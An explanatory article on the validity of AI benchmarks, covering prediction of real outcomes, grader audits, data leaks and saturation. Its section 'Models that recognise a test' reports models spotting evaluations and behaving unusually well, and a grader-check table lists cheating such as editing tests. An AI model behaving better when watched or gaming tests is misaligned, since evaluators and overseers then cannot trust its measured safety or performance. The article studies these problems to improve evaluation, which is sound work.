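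The quality of the work followed a different pattern. Experts graded the writing and analysis tasks on a seven-point scale. When models worked alone, their average grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 working alone and about 4.35 working with a model, however good the model was. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

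A test of the models alone would therefore have predicted quality gains that didn't appear in the finished work. Merali's payment scheme may have contributed, because every grade from 5 to 7 earned the same bonus, so participants had no financial reason to turn a 5 into a 6. Participants also used a basic chatbot with few tools, and the time savings on tasks that needed other software were too small to distinguish from zero.

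### Using one test to predict another

Real outcomes are expensive to measure, so some researchers use other tests instead. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether scores on four well-known tests of common sense predict success on eight tasks that should require it, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone falsely believes. They tested 23 openly available models from six families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

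The benchmarks were most useful for two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. For these, adding the common-sense scores clearly improved predictions for model families the researchers had left out of the calculation. For the other tasks, the results were weak or depended on the scoring method. On average, a model's rank changed by six places between a benchmark and a task. After allowing for model size, family and scores on unrelated tests, none of the correlations was statistically significant, although 23 models are few for so many adjustments. Some tasks were also very small. One of the worst predicted had only 31 items, so even an excellent benchmark might not have predicted its scores.

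Correcting a benchmark's faults didn't make it a better predictor. Gevers and Daelemans compared each of the four benchmarks with a filtered or reworded version, and most of the revised versions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. The same irrelevant skill could raise scores on both the original and the task, so the higher correlation doesn't make the original's faults desirable.

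Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, shows that the answer can also depend on the kind of statistical test. The study uses a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 with 12 benchmarks. Four of them are "economic" benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, including OpenAI's GDPval. Of the 421 model configurations in the data, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. (A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how long it reasons.)

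The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks share something that sets them apart from the rest. Scores on all 12 benchmarks rose together, as they would with a single general factor. A second factor had a value of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to show that it captured more variance than expected from random data. Removing the part of each score that release date could predict still left only one factor. By this test, the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate capability.

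To test whether several factors predict a missing score better than one overall average does, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The improvement disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

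Both results can be right, because a group of benchmarks may have too little in common to count as a separate factor, especially with only 96 configurations, and still contain some information that an average loses. Three factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to economic tasks. Separate scores are therefore worth publishing on a leaderboard, but a high score on an economic benchmark isn't evidence of a distinct talent for paid work. Neither test used an outcome from outside the leaderboard, so neither shows how well the models would do in a job.

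### Models that recognise a test

A result can also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic describes significant rates of such recognition and says the model doesn't always mention it. If a model recognises the same test on every run and behaves well each time, its safety score will be highly repeatable but may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic had seen this risk in earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes the company's finding that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted the model to commit crimes such as blackmail because it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour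 in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Testers can look for comments about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but runs without such comments may also be affected.

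## How can benchmark makers test and improve validity?

Benchmark makers can look for leaks, shortcuts and faulty graders before anyone relies on their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka present Kane's argument-based account of validity as steps to repeat, so makers can revise a claim that fails a test.

### An error-finding test, step by step

Suppose a publisher of biology journals wants an AI model to look for errors in submitted papers. A team takes 100 papers that specialists consider sound and plants three errors in each. The best model finds 240 of the 300, a score of 80%. (All the figures for this test are invented.)

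The team starts with the intended use. The publisher plans to send every flagged paper to an extra specialist, so the claim is that the model will find about 80% of the serious errors in submissions, with few enough false alarms for the specialists to handle. Suppose one submission in ten contains a serious error, and the specialists can handle 200 extra reviews per 1,000 submissions. The model would flag 80 of the 100 flawed papers, leaving room for false alarms on 120 of the 900 sound ones, or about 13%. If the false-alarm rate were higher, the claim would fail no matter how many errors the model found.

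Next, the team defines a serious error as a mistake or omission that leaves a main conclusion unsupported, and lists five types: wrong calculations, unsuitable statistics, misreported citations, flawed study design and missing information. Two biologists who haven't seen the answer key then mark the serious errors in a sample of passages. If they often disagree, the claim fails, because the answer key would reflect one person's opinion.

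The items must also cover the whole definition. The team planted 60 errors of each type, and the model found 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 50% of them, in the order listed above. The average is 80% only because every type has equal weight. If half of all serious errors in real submissions were missing information and the other four types shared the rest equally, the model would find 69%. The team therefore collects 80 errors that specialists found in past submissions. If the model finds far fewer than 80% of these, the claim fails. Even this check may overstate the model's ability, because it leaves out errors the specialists missed.

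The team then lists other explanations for the high score and tests each one.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags almost everything | Give it unaltered papers | False alarms on more than 13% of them |
| It remembers the original papers | Compare papers from before and after its training | A high score only on the older papers |
| It notices the editing, not the error | Make harmless edits in the same way | It flags harmless edits about as often |
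| Vague criticism earns credit | Grade one all-purpose report against every paper | That report earns much of the model's credit |
| The grader is too lenient | Ask specialists to regrade a sample | They reject many of the credited answers |

Suppose the model passes all five checks, with false alarms on 11% of sound papers, but finds only 44 of the 80 natural errors (55%, with a margin of error of about 11 points). The original claim then fails. Most of the errors the model missed involve missing information. The results still support the narrower claim that the model finds most planted errors of the other four types in this publisher's papers, with a tolerable number of false alarms.

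The publisher also has to narrow its use of the model. Out of every 1,000 submissions, the model would flag 55 flawed papers and 99 sound ones, few enough for the publisher to check. It would pass the other 846, but 45 of those, about 5%, would contain a serious error. Editors could give flagged papers an extra review, but every paper would still need the normal one. Even this use would fail if, in a trial, editors with the model's reports accepted as many flawed papers as editors without them.

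### Two real tests of error finding

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly all the errors in the first version, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting information. The best system then caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the categories without knowing how common each kind is in real papers. The study also didn't measure false alarms. The more successful systems tended to make more comments, which may explain some of their success.

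Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, came closer to a full argument for validity. They planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and tested twelve AI reviewers on altered and clean copies. The papers were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the originals. *FLAWS* (2025) lists inserting errors without leaving traces of the editing among the main difficulties in building such a test.

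The grading is less secure. Three models from different companies judged whether each review had caught the planted errors, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. But models that agree can all be wrong, and Zubeldia and colleagues compared the grading with a person's on only one paper. To check for false alarms about mathematics, they used a component of Skepthical, their own reviewer and one of the twelve being tested. If that component wrongly accepts an objection, Skepthical could raise the same objection without losing credit.

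Low scores can also have causes other than a lack of capability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors with one-sentence instructions and 37.3% with detailed ones. Testing it with only the short instructions would have underestimated its capability.

### Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist from their review of 445 benchmark papers. The table applies it to the invented test.

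| Recommendation | What the error-finding team would do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say what counts as a serious error and report each type separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Make sure models don't lose credit for the layout of their reports |
| Build a representative dataset | Match the papers and errors to real submissions, and check every item |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Disclose items from earlier tests and compare the results |
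| Prepare for contamination | Test for memorised papers and hold some items back |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the number of errors and publish error bars |
| Analyse the models' errors | Find out which errors models miss, and whether something irrelevant explains the misses |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why finding planted errors matters to editors |

Bean and colleagues suggest using the list from the design stage and publishing it with a reason for every skipped item. The list covers some matters that the worked argument left out, such as reused data. For example, questions reused from a mathematics exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on them wouldn't predict success with larger numbers.

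A team could complete most of the checklist without naming a result that would prove its claim wrong. For instance, it could report an error analysis and keep the same claim whatever the analysis found. The validity argument guards against this by requiring the team to state in advance which result would prove the claim wrong. The reviewers based their recommendations on the papers they read and their own discussions, not on a comparison of benchmarks that followed them with benchmarks that didn't. The recommendations are sensible, but nobody has measured how much they improve validity.

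### Testing the grader before the models

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues introduced a coding benchmark with 100 tasks written by software engineers. Before testing any model, they ran each task's grader on submissions they already knew to be correct or incorrect.

| Submission | Required verdict | Tasks with this check |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reference solution | Full credit | 100 |
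| The original code, unchanged | No credit | 100 |
| An inert change, such as an added comment | No credit | 100 |
| A different correct solution | Pass | 35 |
| A lazy or empty solution | Low score | 42 |
| An attempt to cheat, such as editing the tests | Fail | 30 |

The checks on all 100 tasks catch only gross faults. Every test in SWE-bench also accepted the official fix, yet many rejected other correct fixes. Running the grader on a different correct solution can expose that fault, but 65 of the 100 tasks lack this check. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders and to publish how often the judge and the graders disagree.

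Most criteria earn partial credit, but failing an essential one caps the score, for example at 60%, and breaking certain rules reduces it to zero. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite this as a case where the rules caught bad behaviour. A faulty rule could produce the same pattern, so someone would have to read the rejected code to find out whether the zeros were deserved.

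They also chose the final tasks for their difficulty. This keeps top models from bunching near 100%, but the tasks are harder than ordinary requests, so the leading score of 67.3% doesn't estimate success on those. Selecting for difficulty can also favour faulty tasks, because an unfair grader makes a task look hard. A senior engineer reviewed every task, which reduces that risk.

*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, reports a similar check. People labelled each submission as good or bad before it was graded. The graders accepted all 96 reference solutions after some repairs, accepted 85 alternative solutions and rejected 21 empty submissions. But an empty submission is easy to reject, so this is little evidence of how a grader would treat a plausible but wrong design.

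### Letting outsiders check

A total score hides patterns that individual answers can reveal. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing each item, the model's response, the score for that response and the test conditions. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

One of its examples is a set of logic questions from bAbI. If wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, the model should conclude that Emily is afraid of mice. A statistical analysis grouped the questions by which models got them right, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Success therefore depended partly on which animal was the answer, which can't be seen from the total score. One possible explanation is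 that some models tended to name the scarier animal.

Publishing test items makes leaks more likely, and preparing the data takes work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that testers already have the responses and could delay publication or limit access to approved researchers. Those measures would slow leaks but also keep some outsiders from checking the data.

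Users also need to know whether a benchmark covers the work they care about. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for checking this. A user describes a task, a language model turns the description into sample questions, and the tool looks for similar items among about 70,000 from existing benchmarks. For writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A high score for "coding" may therefore be weak evidence that a model can write Go.

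These percentages are rough because a language model judged relevance. On one set of searches, it rated the results' relevance at 0.88 on average, while human practitioners rated it at 0.58. But a simple keyword search turned up similar gaps, which suggests that the tool didn't create them. An item can also match a topic without testing much knowledge of it. Some models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on items the tool found in HellaSwag. One of those items was about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and choosing a likely continuation for it requires little knowledge of the religion.

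In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and list the results of any audit, unstated requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without describing how it had built or checked the test.

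Publishing the evidence against each faulty task lets other people repair a benchmark. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro that leaves out only tasks with published evidence of a fault. OpenAI had judged about 30% of the 731 tasks broken, but its audit led to the removal of only one, while another public audit led to the removal of 112. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task.

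### When higher reliability means less coverage

Benchmark makers can raise reliability by making items more alike, but the test may then measure less of the construct. Suppose the skills needed to find the five types of error correlate at 0.3. Two items of the same type correlate at 0.5, and two of different types at 0.15. The team can include at most 20 items.

| Test | Reliability | Correlation with skill at finding all five types |
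|---|---|---|
| 20 items of one type | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Four items of each type | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The narrow test is more reliable because its items agree more closely. For 20 items that all correlate at 0.5,

reliability = (20 × 0.5) / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

But skill at finding one type correlates at only 0.66 with skill at finding all five, and noise lowers this to 0.65.

Keeping only the items that best separate models can also lower validity. Testers measure an item's discrimination by correlating success on it with the score on all the other items. Selecting for high discrimination therefore favours items that the same models tend to get right. In the extreme case, every model gets either everything right or everything wrong, and 20 items provide no more information than one. Reliability is then 1. But if the models' abilities follow a bell curve and the top half get everything right,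 the score's correlation with ability is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A less uniform test with a reliability of 0.90 could have a correlation of 0.95. Beyond a certain point, then, making items correlate more strongly with one another raises reliability but lowers validity, which psychologists call the attenuation paradox.

A filter that kept only items that discriminate between systems would delete Litvak's seven undetected omissions, because no system found them. Editors would then see higher scores and lose the evidence of a weakness common to every system. It is safer to use discrimination to decide which items to inspect. An item that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key, while an item that every model fails may be faulty or just difficult.

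### Private tests, leaks and saturation

Keeping items secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but doesn't rule it out. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a model through a company's servers sends the company every question. The company could store those questions and later train on them. The claim in an abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that with private-only benchmarks "contamination becomes impossible by design" is therefore too strong.

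Outsiders found faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading its tasks, which they could not have done if the tasks had been secret. A private benchmark's owner may also sell services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the items private while publishing the definition of the construct, the scoring method and the evidence of validity. The makers of the SAT, an American college admissions test, similarly keep live questions secret but publish studies of how well scores predict university grades.

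Publishing a sample of the tasks is a partial solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their 100 tasks. If these 24 were a random sample and outsiders found no faults in them, about ten of the 100 could still be faulty. An independent auditor with access to all the tasks could give stronger assurance without making them public.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, question whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They studied saturation, the state in which the top models' scores are too close to separate, in 60 benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

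R = (top score − fifth score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five are almost tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference between public and private ones. They conclude that private test sets alone don't prevent saturation.

That conclusion comes from comparing only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage from secrecy.

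The index also doesn't measure whether test items have leaked. Top models can have similar scores because they have all mastered the task, even if none has seen the items. A leak that helps only one model can widen the gap between top models and make the benchmark look less saturated. Private tests could therefore saturate as fast as public ones and still give scores that are less inflated by leaks.

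The estimate that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated depends on how the number of items enters the index. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number when calculating uncertainty, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on 10,000 items, the uncertainty is calculated as if there were only 100 items, and the index is 0.47, which counts as moderate saturation. With all 10,000 items, the gap would be nearly nine standard errors and the index almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, although the benchmarks' order changed little.

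Saturation of a valid benchmark can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task. Dan and colleagues now use a harder subset of their repaired SWE-Bench Pro to separate the leading systems, and they recommend the full set for weaker models.

### Who would pay?

Running models on a benchmark can be cheap, but checking the benchmark takes much more work. Litvak reports that running GPT-5.5 on all ten papers cost about $3. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors instead of verifying all 100 by hand, and calls verification the bottleneck. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, 39 engineers helped write tasks, but the final 100 tasks include work by only 17 of them. NIST says that automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but these organisations are also the least able to do such checks.

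Companies that fund benchmarks often have a stake in the results. Toptal, which produced ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs a network of freelance experts, so it has a business reason to promote expert-written tests. Public funding avoids some of these conflicts. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. The Google engineer Satish Chandra suggests in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that a community effort may be more practical than having one organisation bear the cost.

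The publisher has good reason to fund the error-finding test, since a wrong decision would hurt it and it already has records of errors in past submissions. Other publishers could contribute papers and specialists' time. If money were short, the team could start with the unaltered papers and the natural errors. Those two checks would show whether the publisher had the resources to follow up the model's alarms and how many real errors the model would miss.
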